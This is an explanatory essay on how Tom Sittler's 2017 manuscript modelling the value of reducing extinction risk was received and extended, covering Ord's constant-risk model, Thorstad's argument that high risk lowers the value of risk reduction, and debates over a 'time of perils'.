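# How Tom Sittler's 2017 Paper on the Value of the Long-Term Future Was Received and Used

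## The 2017 paper, its debt to Toby Ord and its first readers

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects on the far future. Its best-known practical conclusion is that few uses of money or effort do as much good as reducing extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out. The argument is that civilisation could last for millions of years, so even a small cut in that chance protects an enormous number of future lives. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew from this the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. Existential risk includes both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

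In December 2017 Tom Sittler, then an undergraduate, posted a paper on how much a cut in extinction risk is worth and what one has to assume to get an enormous answer. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018, manuscript of 2 January 2018) took its central model from an unpublished draft by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Its central result is that if every century carries the same extinction risk, halving this century's risk adds only half a century to humanity's expected lifespan, whether the risk is high or low.

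Tom Adamczewski wrote the paper under the name Thomas M. Sittler, which appears on the manuscript, but now publishes as Adamczewski. One online bibliography lists the paper as Adamczewski (2017), and later authors mostly cite it under that name too, often as an unpublished manuscript.

### The formula and the constant-risk model

Sittler divides the future into equal periods, conveniently centuries, and adds up what each one can be expected to contain:

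V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

P(t) is the probability that humanity reaches century t. N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings in that century if humanity reaches it, and Q(t) is the average value of their lives during that century. This approach assumes that value adds up across beings and times and that only outcomes matter.

Even without numbers, the formula separates outcomes that the term "existential risk" groups together. Extinction lowers P. A permanent, repressive world regime lowers Q, perhaps below zero. If a civilisation never spreads into space, P and Q may still be high while N is much smaller than it could have been. Sittler therefore prefers to speak only of extinction risk when modelling P.

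The constant-risk model holds N and Q fixed and gives every century the same extinction risk r. Suppose someone acts now and cuts this century's risk, and only this century's, by a fraction f of its level. The risk drops from r to r(1 − f), so humanity gets to the end of the century with probability 1 − r(1 − f). To get to the end of the second century it must also survive at the old odds, which multiplies that figure by 1 − r. The third century multiplies it by 1 − r again, and so on:

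P(t) = (1 − r(1 − f)) × (1 − r)ᵗ⁻¹

Since every century is now worth the same amount, the value of the future is proportional to the number of centuries humanity can expect to complete. Call that number D. It is the sum of P(t) over all t. The series 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … adds up to 1/r, which gives

D = (1 − r(1 − f)) / r = 1/r − 1 + f

The fraction f stands by itself at the end, with no r attached. Whatever the risk, cutting it by f adds f centuries.

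If r is 20%, D is 0.8/0.2, or 4 centuries, with no action. Halving this century's risk to 10% raises D to 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 centuries. If r is 2%, D is 0.98/0.02, or 49 centuries, with no action, and halving this century's risk to 1% raises it to 0.99/0.02, or 49.5 centuries. The action is worth the same half a century in both cases, even though the future is far longer in the second.

This is because the action's value is the increase in the chance of survival multiplied by the expected length of the future. At 20% risk, the action raises the chance of surviving this century by ten percentage points, and survival brings an expected 5 centuries, counting the present one. At 2%, it raises the chance by only one percentage point, but survival brings an expected 50 centuries. The expected gain is half a century in both cases. Either there is little future to save or there is little one can do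 to save it, and Sittler quotes Ord as saying that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes."

All of this depends on measuring the action as a relative reduction, a fraction of whatever risk exists. An absolute reduction, a fixed number of percentage points, is worth more when risk is low. Removing one percentage point adds 0.01/r centuries, which is a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and ten times that, half a century, when it is 2%. Ord prefers the relative measure because percentage points should get harder to remove as fewer remain. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how hard it is to reduce risk. Sittler calls it "fairly natural" but offers no data for it.

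Half a century of civilisation is still a very large good. Ord argues, and Sittler repeats, that the benefit is roughly proportionate to the difficulty of getting it. Halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies, or living with much stronger security and surveillance.

An arithmetic error in the manuscript makes the gap between the two measures look larger than it is. Before he introduces diminishing returns, Sittler finds that removing risk this century adds centuries at a rate of 1/r, and he concludes that halving a 1% risk would add fifty centuries. But halving a 1% risk removes 0.005, which adds 0.005 × 100, or half a century. He seems to have multiplied by 0.5 instead. When he then gets half a century by the relative method and calls it "dramatically lower", he is comparing it with the mistaken fifty. The constant-risk result does not depend on this passage and still holds.

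### The trivial model

Sittler's target is a simpler calculation that he thinks people often use informally when they argue for work on extinction risk. Following Ord, he calls it the trivial model:

V = (1 − R)A

Here A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential, and R is the total risk that it never does. If A is astronomically large, so is any non-negligible fraction of it, and a tiny reduction in R does more good than work on any other cause.

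Sittler first objects that the model counts only complete success. A civilisation that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out may not have fulfilled its potential, but it has clearly achieved something, and the formula assigns it no value. R, the risk over the whole of the future, is also very hard to estimate, and it is even harder to estimate how much anyone today could change it. He thinks the worst mistake is to treat R as if it were the risk this century.

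Suppose the risk is 1% a century and "full potential" means surviving the next thousand centuries. The chance of doing so is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000, so R is above 99.99%. Halving this century's risk lowers R by about 0.00002 percentage points. Someone who made that mistake and took this century's 1% for R would think the same action had lowered R by 0.5 percentage points, and would overstate its value by a factor of more than 20,000.

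Preventing extinction could still matter more than anything else, and Sittler lists the extra assumptions under which it would. Risk might fall to a very low level once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Population might grow fast enough to offset the risk. Or an action taken now might lower the risk in every later century as well as in this one. Ord thought such actions plausibly exist. His examples are gaining arms-control experience with nuclear weapons that carries over to other dangers, doing foundational research on existential risk, and building stable institutions to deal with new risks.

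In the last case, the cut f applies in every century, so D becomes (1 − r(1 − f)) / (r(1 − f)). Permanently halving a 20% risk raises the expected duration from 4 centuries to 9, a gain of 5. Permanently halving a 2% risk raises it from 49 to 99, a gain of 50. Because r no longer cancels, the level of risk matters a great deal again. The independence from r therefore applies to temporary reductions of a constant risk, and a critic who thinks that safety work has lasting effects need not dispute the mathematics.

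### Whose model it is

Sittler's paper builds on Toby Ord's 2014 draft, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*. In the abstract, Ord describes a "simple and natural model" in which the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming, and promises to show which assumptions would make it vast. The central part of Sittler's paper follows the same plan. Sittler lists the draft in his references as a personal communication, under a slightly different title.

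Sittler carefully credits Ord with the starting point for his treatment of P(t), the argument for diminishing returns, the observation that the two effects of low risk cancel exactly, and the label "trivial model". He also credits him with two reasons why risk might fall and with the idea of lasting reductions. He does not credit Ord with the wider formula with N and Q, some of the equations for the variants, or the long discussions of population growth and of whether the future will be good.

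Ord published the model himself in 2020, as Appendix E of *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. Sittler describes the appendix as even more compressed than the draft. By then the manuscript had become convenient to cite, and others began to share the credit for the model. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the model in a paper arguing that high risk weakens the case for preventing extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper says that Ord and Adamczewski originally developed the model. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report that extends the model, credits it to Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski.

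In a 2022 comment on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Sittler told Thorstad that he felt uneasy about sharing credit because the model was definitely Ord's work. He described his own contribution as a more explicit exposition (or, "depending on your perspective, plodding and equation-laden"), a discussion of around 7,000 words compared with Ord's 3,000, and some extensions. He now thought the extensions were "not worth mathematising" and his old fondness for them sophomoric. He added that because Appendix E is so short, people who see only the published record might underrate Ord and overrate Sittler.

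Thorstad replied that Sittler was perhaps being too modest. He had read both texts carefully and said he would not have learned as much from either one alone.

Sittler's and Thorstad's claims are compatible. The manuscript supports Sittler's account of who invented the model, since it attributes the constant-risk argument and its main exceptions to Ord. Thorstad was talking about what a reader gets from the manuscript, and for years this longer text had the advantage of setting out each step of the algebra while Ord's version was unpublished.

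### The first readers

Sittler announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *The expected value of the long-term future*. The longest response came from an employee of the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering. The commenter, who had read the 30 December version, called the paper "a nice, systematic overview" and went through it almost line by line.

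The most technical objection was to the formula itself. Multiplying expected population by expected quality of life does not, in general, give the expected value of the future, because the quality of life in a heavily populated future ought to count for more. For example, if two futures are equally likely, one with population 1 and quality 1 and the other with population 9 and quality 9, their values are 1 and 81, so the expected value is 41. The average population and average quality are both 5, so the formula gives only 25. If the population of 9 instead has quality 1 and the population of 1 has quality 9, the expected value is 9, but the formula still gives 25.

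In the manuscript of 2 January, Sittler deals with this by stating his assumptions before the formula. He assumes that population and quality are independent across possible futures, which is the condition under which the shortcut works. He also assumes that population in a given century is independent of how soon extinction will come, which lets P and N appear as separate factors. He concedes that either assumption could be false, and gives an example for each. If advanced technology both supports more people and improves their lives, population and quality will rise together. If humanity settles many star systems that no single disaster can reach, large populations will coincide with low extinction risk.

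Two of the other objections concerned the constant-risk model. The commenter doubted that reducing risk now would leave later risk unchanged, since building up the United Nations, for example, might help against all kinds of conflict for a long time. Constant risk also seemed unlikely, because a self-sustaining colony on Mars should make extinction much less probable. After reading further, the commenter saw that later sections of the paper covered both possibilities, and asked only for an earlier pointer to them.

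A subtler complaint was about cost. If each unit of f costs the same, then halving the risk costs as much as eliminating the remaining half. But the December version quoted Ord as saying that halving the risk is about equally hard wherever one starts, which implies that each further halving should cost about as much as the last and that complete elimination would be impossible. The January version drops the quotation and refers only to reducing the risk by some fraction. This avoids the contradiction but leaves open how much larger fractions would cost. That hardly matters for the main result, which compares the same fraction at different levels of risk.

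Ord had suggested that later generations might come to take extinction seriously whatever anyone does now, and Sittler treated this as strengthening the case for reducing risk. The commenter thought it strengthened the case in one way and weakened it in another. If later generations will protect themselves, the future is longer and getting them there is worth more, but work now on risks that arise in their time is worth less, since they would have done that work anyway. In the January version, Sittler claims only that the case for reducing risk "this century" gets stronger.

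Other, smaller changes also match the comment. The manuscript has the abstract and more exact references that the commenter had asked for. It no longer includes a passage calling extinction risk neglected compared with space colonisation. The commenter had pointed out that climate change alone attracts more than 300 billion dollars. The manuscript still contains the typo "not to far off", which the commenter also caught.

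Sittler and the commenter disagreed more about how good the future would be. Sittler argued that those who control the future will probably have good lives, because they could end things if life became unbearable. The danger is for beings who lack that power, as farm animals do today. Leaving the choice to future generations did not much reassure the commenter, who doubted that whoever holds power in a million years will share present values. If the average value of future lives were negative, every century that the constant-risk model adds would count as a loss.

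Another reader on the thread was surprised that the references included no earlier quantitative models and asked whether there really were none. According to the reply, the only known one was Ord's unpublished 2014 draft.

The paper did not become a standard reference straight away. Michael Aird compiled "Crucial questions for longtermists" for the research group Convergence Analysis. In a draft of that list, he asks how high total existential risk is and how it will change over time, which are the quantities Sittler's model depends on, but he does not mention Sittler. His miscellaneous notes for the same project don't mention Sittler either, although they refer several times to *The Precipice*, including its Appendix F. This is only weak evidence that Aird passed over the paper, because he kept his reading lists in several separate files, one for each group of questions.

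## Thorstad's argument that high risk weakens the case for preventing extinction

Arguments for work on existential risk often begin with an alarming estimate. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants in a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used the constant-risk model to argue that greater risk usually doesn't make reducing it more valuable, contrary to what one might expect. Across a range of assumptions, he found that high risk either makes no difference to the value of reducing it or lowers that value.

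Thorstad challenges a combination of two claims that many people hold. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, for example 20%. The astronomical value thesis is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomically high expected value. Thorstad argues that pessimism undermines the thesis unless risk will soon drop to a very low level.

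Thorstad's argument is hard to dismiss because he grants the longtermist's moral principles. He maximises expected value and is willing to count every future life in full. Other critics reject some part of the longtermist's ethics by discounting the welfare of future people, denying that creating happy people is good, or objecting to fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. If Thorstad is right, a longtermist has to give up the astronomical value thesis even if she keeps all her moral principles.

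Thorstad revised the argument for *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in *High risk, low reward* (2023). The 2022 paper uses the name "Ord-Adamczewski model" and lists Sittler's manuscript among its references. The penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* omits references that might identify Thorstad, and its main text credits the model to Ord alone. Sittler appears only in an appendix, as "Adamcewski" (a misspelling of Adamczewski), where Thorstad writes that Sittler and Ord both consider only linear growth in value. This is wrong about Sittler, whose January 2018 manuscript covers exponential and cubic growth and has no linear model.

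### What a cut in this century's risk is worth

Thorstad writes v for the value of a century, so a temporary cut in risk by a fraction f is worth fv. This is Sittler's result of f extra centuries in different notation, but Thorstad emphasizes that even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v. With 8 billion people alive, v is about 800 billion years of life, so removing a trillionth of the risk is worth less than one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

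A pessimist might prefer to measure risk reduction in percentage points. If f now stands for the amount subtracted from r, the action is worth fv/r. This makes the pessimist's case weaker than before, because a percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. The action still can't be worth more than v, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. Eliminating a 20% risk and eliminating a 0.2% risk are each worth v.

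A more general formula explains these results. Cutting this century's risk raises the chance of reaching each later century by the same proportion, fr/(1 − r), so the action is worth that proportion of the value of the whole future. When r is 20% and f is 10%, the proportion is one fortieth. The action can have astronomical value only if the future does, and a constant risk of 20% makes the future worth only 4v.

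But r here stands for both the risk this century and the risk in each later century. Sittler at first uses r₁ for the former and r for the latter. The expected duration is then (1 − r₁)/r, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × r₁/r centuries. Halving a 20% risk adds half a century if later centuries are just as dangerous, but five centuries if the later risk is 2%. Reducing this century's risk is therefore more valuable when that risk is high and less valuable when later risk is high, and the two effects cancel only because the model sets the risks equal.

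So the argument depends on risk staying high, but estimates like Ord's cover only the near future. One reader raised this when Thorstad posted a version of the argument that defined pessimism as high risk *per century*. Thorstad agreed that the term was a bit misleading. He had tried defining it by this century's risk alone, but then had to keep repeating that he was assuming constant risk. Whether risk will stay high is a separate dispute. A pessimist who accepts constant risk can still try to make the future more valuable in some other way.

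### Growth in value

The obvious way is to let later centuries be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. If the Nth century from now is worth N times v, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it is worth N² times v, the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The draft of *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which gives fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³. For a 10% cut, the results are as follows.

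| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of the action at every level of risk, but raises it far more when risk is low. The action is worth 100 times as much at a risk of 0.2% per century as at 20% under linear growth, and 11,100 times as much under quadratic growth. This is because growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, and at 20% risk humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries.

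How badly this damages the astronomical value thesis depends on what counts as astronomical, and Thorstad sets no threshold. At 20% risk, 4.5v clearly falls short. But at 2% risk, which is still alarming for a single century, the same action is worth 495 present centuries under quadratic growth.

Sittler's own example of growth contains a mistake. He assumes that population grows just fast enough to offset the risk. At 10% risk, the chance of survival is multiplied by 0.9 each century, so growth of one ninth, or about 11%, per century keeps the expected number of people constant. After 15 centuries the population is 4.9 times today's, which Sittler thinks the Earth alone could sustain. He calculates that halving this century's risk would then add 25/3 centuries of civilisation at the current population, or 6.3 trillion years of life.

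His general formula gives a tenth of that. Over n centuries, the gain in centuries at the current population is

f × n × r/(1 − r)

which for this example is 0.5 × 15 × 0.1/0.9, or 5/6. In the printed calculation he leaves out the factor r, which is 0.1. The mistaken "fifty centuries" earlier in the manuscript has the same cause.

The correction matters because Sittler concludes from the example that reducing extinction risk could be a top priority even without the assumption that humanity will settle space, provided the risk over the next few centuries is not too high. But halving the risk is worth half a century even with no growth. Growth raises this to 5/6 of a century over the 15 centuries, and to 4/3 if one also counts later centuries and assumes the population stays at its new level permanently. Reducing extinction risk may still be a top priority if halving it is cheap enough, but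 growth on this scale adds little to the case.

One can get any answer by assuming faster exponential growth. In the draft's appendix, Thorstad shows that the value of the future becomes infinite once growth fully offsets risk. Growth exactly offsets risk in Sittler's example, so Sittler has to end it after a fixed number of centuries. Neither thinks such growth can last. Sittler notes that physics rules it out, and that a civilisation spreading through space in all directions can at best grow with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates that if income per head started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

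Thorstad is also wary of assuming cubic growth. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and a civilisation would have to be very intent on expansion to start soon and spread in every direction at once for many centuries. When a reader proposed cubic growth in the online discussion, Thorstad replied that even growth with the fifth power of time would make a 10% cut in risk worth only about 24,000v at 20% risk. He took this to show that it takes very fast growth to raise the value of cutting risk as much as a little more optimism about risk would.

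Another reader thought all these curves had the wrong shape. An advanced civilisation might expand extremely fast and then run out of places to go, so its value would follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The upper limit could be more than a billion times the value of the present century, judging by how little of the sun's energy humanity now uses. Thorstad replied that he had not considered logistic growth and invited the reader to work it out. He added that a vast future value matters less if humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to reach it.

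That reply is right but does not settle the matter. Suppose, as a crude version of the curve, that each century is worth v for the next k centuries and a billion v ever after. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 0.1 × (1 − r)ᵏ × a billion v. With a constant risk of 20%, that is about 11 million v if the jump comes after ten centuries, about 1,400v if it comes after fifty, and almost nothing if it comes after a hundred. With a jump after ten centuries, raising the risk from 2% to 20% lowers the value by a factor of less than eight. So a pessimist who expects an early and enormous expansion can still hold the astronomical value thesis, even if risk never falls.

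The argument then depends on how soon such an expansion could happen. One reader suggested that the number of self-sustaining colonies might double every century. Thorstad thought this rather fast, since it would mean more than a million planets within twenty centuries, and the nearest other star system is over four light years away. The reader replied that colonies could also be on asteroids or in artificial habitats. If each colony were worth as much as the Earth is today, and the doubling stopped after twenty centuries, a 10% cut at 20% risk would be worth well over a thousand times as much as the present century. Thorstad's doubts about the speed of settlement therefore matter more to his conclusion than the comparison of linear and quadratic growth.

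### Cutting the risk in every century

A pessimist can also hope that work done now will reduce later risks. Thorstad accepts that new institutions might do this for several centuries, but shows that it would not help much, because eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth exactly N times v. An action can be worth much more than that only if it affects the very distant future, and he finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today, or their successors, will still be at work millions of years from now.

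Suppose nonetheless that an action cuts the risk by f in every century, for ever. Thorstad finds that it is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. This follows directly from section 3.3 of Sittler's paper, which gives the expected duration after such a cut. Subtracting the duration without it leaves

(1 − r(1 − f)) / (r(1 − f)) − (1 − r)/r = f / (r(1 − f))

Sittler gives the rate at which duration rises with f, 1/((1 − f)²r), rather than this difference, but integrating that rate from zero to f gives the same result. He also noted that the value of lasting cuts in risk, an idea he got from Ord, can be overwhelming if risk is very low but modest if it is high. Sittler had therefore already made the point in his manuscript that pessimism weakens the case for such cuts.

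Thorstad calculates that at 20% risk, a 10% cut in every future century is worth five ninths of v. A 90% cut, which would permanently lower the risk to 2%, is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as f approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could eliminate existential risk for all time.

In the draft of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a constant extinction risk reduces the expected value of far-future benefits much as a discount rate does, because nobody benefits in a century that humanity does not reach. A risk of 20% a century works like a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. People who think far-future benefits should count for less often defend a discount rate by saying that later welfare matters less, which many philosophers find hard to justify. Extinction risk gives them a reason that does not depend on that assumption. Thorstad also thinks his argument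 could make consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, less demanding, since it would no longer require people to neglect present poverty for the sake of the far future.

### One century's risk and the total risk

Sittler warned against confusing the risk this century with the total risk over the future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds a related problem in a well-known calculation by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

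The multiplication is correct only if the reduction applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. If the risk per century is r, humanity survives that long with probability (1 − r) raised to the power of ten million. For this to reach even one in a hundred million, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). Someone who puts the present risk at 20% would have to cut it by a factor of about 100,000 and keep it there. A tiny reduction in total risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in each century's risk, and people alive now have little control over most of those centuries.

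Thorstad does not mention Sittler or the trivial model when he discusses this mistake. His reasoning is close to Sittler's, but he applies it to a published estimate and calculates how much safer each century would have to be.

The other two mistakes are to ignore background risk and to neglect how populations change. Background risk is the risk of human extinction from all other causes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. The most favourable of their three models gave a cost of between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. It assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which ignores all other dangers. Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% a century, which raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces risk only in this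 century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He compares this with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities.

These revisions apply the two results for lasting and temporary cuts, with f as the small share of total risk that the programme removes. If the other dangers were small enough that the total risk was 1% instead of 20%, the $1,000 would fall to $50, and the biosecurity programme would beat the charities.

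In Sittler's growth example, his corrected gain of 5/6 of a century is about 630 billion years of life. At the same benchmark of $100 per year of life, that would justify spending up to $63 trillion to halve this century's risk. This is well short of astronomical value, but cheap and effective work on extinction risk could still easily take priority. Thorstad allows that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and his argument does not apply to those.

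Thorstad objects that longtermists often assume a large and stable population, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden raise a separate challenge from population economics in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models* (2025). Thorstad had earlier described models of Eden's in which starting population growth now, for example by raising children or investing in the economy, can be very important. In those models, this is a serious alternative to spending on extinction risk, even for someone who cares mainly about the far future.

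## The dispute over whether extinction risk will fall: the time of perils

Thorstad's case against the pessimists depends on risk staying high for many centuries, but many pessimists expect it to fall. They think humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself and will be fairly safe once it learns to handle that power. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives this period.

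Sittler had considered this possibility in his 2017 paper, starting from an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. If extinction risk stays constant at any noticeable level, humanity has practically no chance of lasting a billion years. Beckstead thought this conclusion was overconfident, because nobody knows enough about the future, or about how people will prepare for its dangers, to put that chance below 1% or above 99%. He took 1% as a conservative figure. But even a 1% chance would require a constant risk below about one in two million per century.

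Sittler replied that whether 1% sounds cautious or daring settles nothing. One has to say what causes the risk, and he offered two pictures.

In one scenario, a few causes, such as wars between major powers and pandemics, account for most of the danger. If humanity survived another thousand centuries, that would be strong evidence that it had dealt with these causes, because otherwise it would probably have died out. The risk in each century, given survival up to then, should therefore fall over time, even if humanity is unlikely to survive the early centuries.

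The other picture comes from Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far every ball has been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a discovery that probably ends civilisation. If the urn is bottomless, new draws keep bringing new dangers, even if people have learned to live with the old ones. Even if the risk of extinction were only one in a million per century, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about 1 in 22,000. Sittler thought that a very low probability of lasting that long no longer looks overconfident once one sees that humanity must survive each of ten million centuries.

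Extinction risk might fall once humanity has developed, and survived, all the major feasible technologies, a state Ord calls technological maturity. But getting there could itself be deadly. If it takes 500 technologies that each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.7%. Risk could also fall if humanity settled around many stars, because only dangers that could reach the whole settled region would still threaten everyone.

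This shows what Beckstead and someone who believes risk is constant disagree about. It doesn't refute him, since he can reach 1% by giving the few-causes picture a modest probability.

### What a fall in risk is worth

Sittler's equation covers any event that lowers risk for good, including later generations deciding to protect themselves. Let r be the risk per century before the event, q the risk afterwards, and N the number of dangerous centuries. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of completing a later century t is

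P(t) = (1 − r(1 − f)) × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − q)ᵗ⁻ᴺ

The three factors are the chances of surviving this century, the other dangerous centuries and the safer ones up to t. In Sittler's example, risk drops from 10% to 0.1% after ten centuries. He gives the expected duration as 351 + 39f centuries, so halving this century's risk adds 19.5 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk had stayed at 10%. (A wrong exponent in a footnote throws his figures off slightly. Summing the equation gives 354 + 39.35f.)

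Thorstad values the same action at

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed v. The second is the gain afterwards. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Humanity then has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, and if it does, it can expect (1 − q)/q safer centuries. In Sittler's example, the terms are 0.65fv and 38.70fv, for a total of 39.35fv.

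The two formulas match exactly because subtracting the expected duration without the action from the duration with it, in Sittler's model, gives Thorstad's expression with v set to 1. In his 2022 forum comment, Sittler said that none of his own extensions of Ord's model appeared in Thorstad's article, at least in the last draft he had read. The equivalence does not show that Thorstad borrowed from Sittler, since anyone who lets a constant risk drop once and adds up the centuries will get this result, and Thorstad had also read Ord's draft.

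Thorstad concludes that the time of perils can rescue the astronomical value thesis on two conditions: the dangerous period must be short and the later risk must be very low. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, with risk at 20% throughout the dangerous period, he gives these values:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
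| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The text of both the working paper and the later draft gives a figure of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%. The table is correct, since a risk of 0.1% gives 16v and 160v requires a risk of 0.01%.

*High risk, low reward* illustrates the point with a person who faces a 20% chance of death each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life would follow, they should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

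Pessimism about present risk can also strengthen the case for reducing it here, as a reader of Thorstad's forum post pointed out. The second term of his formula grows with the present risk, r, as long as r is below 1/N. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth about 20v if the present risk is 2%, but 160v if it is 20%. Thorstad's claim that high risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable therefore fails in a short time of perils, which many pessimists think they are living in.

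Sittler noted that the equation works for rising risk too. Perhaps every civilisation eventually discovers many technologies that could destroy it, such as weapons that favour attack so heavily that nobody can defend against them. That would also help explain why no one has seen signs of other civilisations. If risk rose from 2% to 20% after ten centuries, halving this century's risk would add only about an eighth of a century.

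### Wisdom, wealth and space

Pessimists usually think risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. A pessimist who expects risk to fall has to explain how people will learn to control what they invent. Thorstad examines three such explanations.

Sagan and Ord say that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity will be safer when its wisdom catches up. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to work out how much particular virtues could achieve. The government of a perfectly united world would be responsible for at most twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population is now, so it would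 have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a far larger change. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity is weaker than it looks because it measures a government's reasons for acting and hardly accounts for the results. A united world might eliminate the danger of war between great powers. But Thorstad is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow quickly, or why it should lower risk a thousandfold. He allows that several virtues together might be enough, and objects only that nobody has made that case in detail.

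Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper *Existential risk and growth* does supply a mechanism. In his model, some people produce consumer goods, C, and others produce safety, H. Output in each sector depends on its technology and on how many people work there, and the risk at any time is

risk = δ × Cᵋ / Hᵝ

where δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption adds less to their welfare, while they have more to lose if they die. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore moves more and more labour and research into safety. Risk may rise for several centuries, but under a range of conditions it then falls exponentially towards zero, which leaves a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve, in which damage first rises with income and then falls.

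Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several objections. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists worry most about engineered pandemics and AI, which come from advancing technology. The proofs would fail if technology replaced consumption in the equation, because technology drives both sectors. Safety research can also create dangers. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it, and Ord himself thinks such research is unwise for that reason. Finally, the model describes what a society ought to spend on safety, but real governments have short election cycles, and each would rather let other countries pay for protection that benefits everyone.

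One reader on the forum asked how fast risk would have to fall. For humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever, the risks of all future centuries must add up to a finite total. Risk proportional to 1/t falls too slowly for this, but risk proportional to 1/t² falls fast enough. Thorstad said in the same discussion that most models need exponential decline or faster, which is stricter than necessary. He also noted that Aschenbrenner gives a reason why safety research should lower risk but has to assume that it does so quickly enough. Thorstad similarly says that if technology drives risk and is advancing rapidly, any model with steadily declining risk needs an explanation for the decline.

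Thorstad's third case is space settlement. An asteroid is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, so settling other worlds would protect humanity well against natural disasters. But Ord puts existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could escape a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or a pandemic designed to kill everyone. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but he expects them to take millennia to establish, which is too long if the time of perils is to be short.

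Readers on the forum thought he underrated the protection that space settlement would offer. A colony on Mars would depend on airlocks and would monitor its environment closely, and it might hear of a plague on Earth before any infected ship arrived. An accidental leak from a laboratory would be even less likely to reach it. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance that all ten would die out in the same century would be about one in ten million.

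The argument holds only if the risks to each settlement are independent. If there is also a 1% chance per century of something that destroys every settlement at once, further settlements cannot bring the total risk below 1%, and a 10% cut in today's risk is worth at most 1.6v. Another reader thought that space settlement might raise the risk, because it is probably easier to send weapons across space than to build trust between distant settlements.

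### Is lasting high risk any more likely?

In the forum discussion, Thorstad described the time of perils hypothesis as a strange path for any quantity to follow. Risk would stay moderate for a long time, then rise, then drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. He thought that without a positive argument for the hypothesis, people should give it a probability below one in a million.

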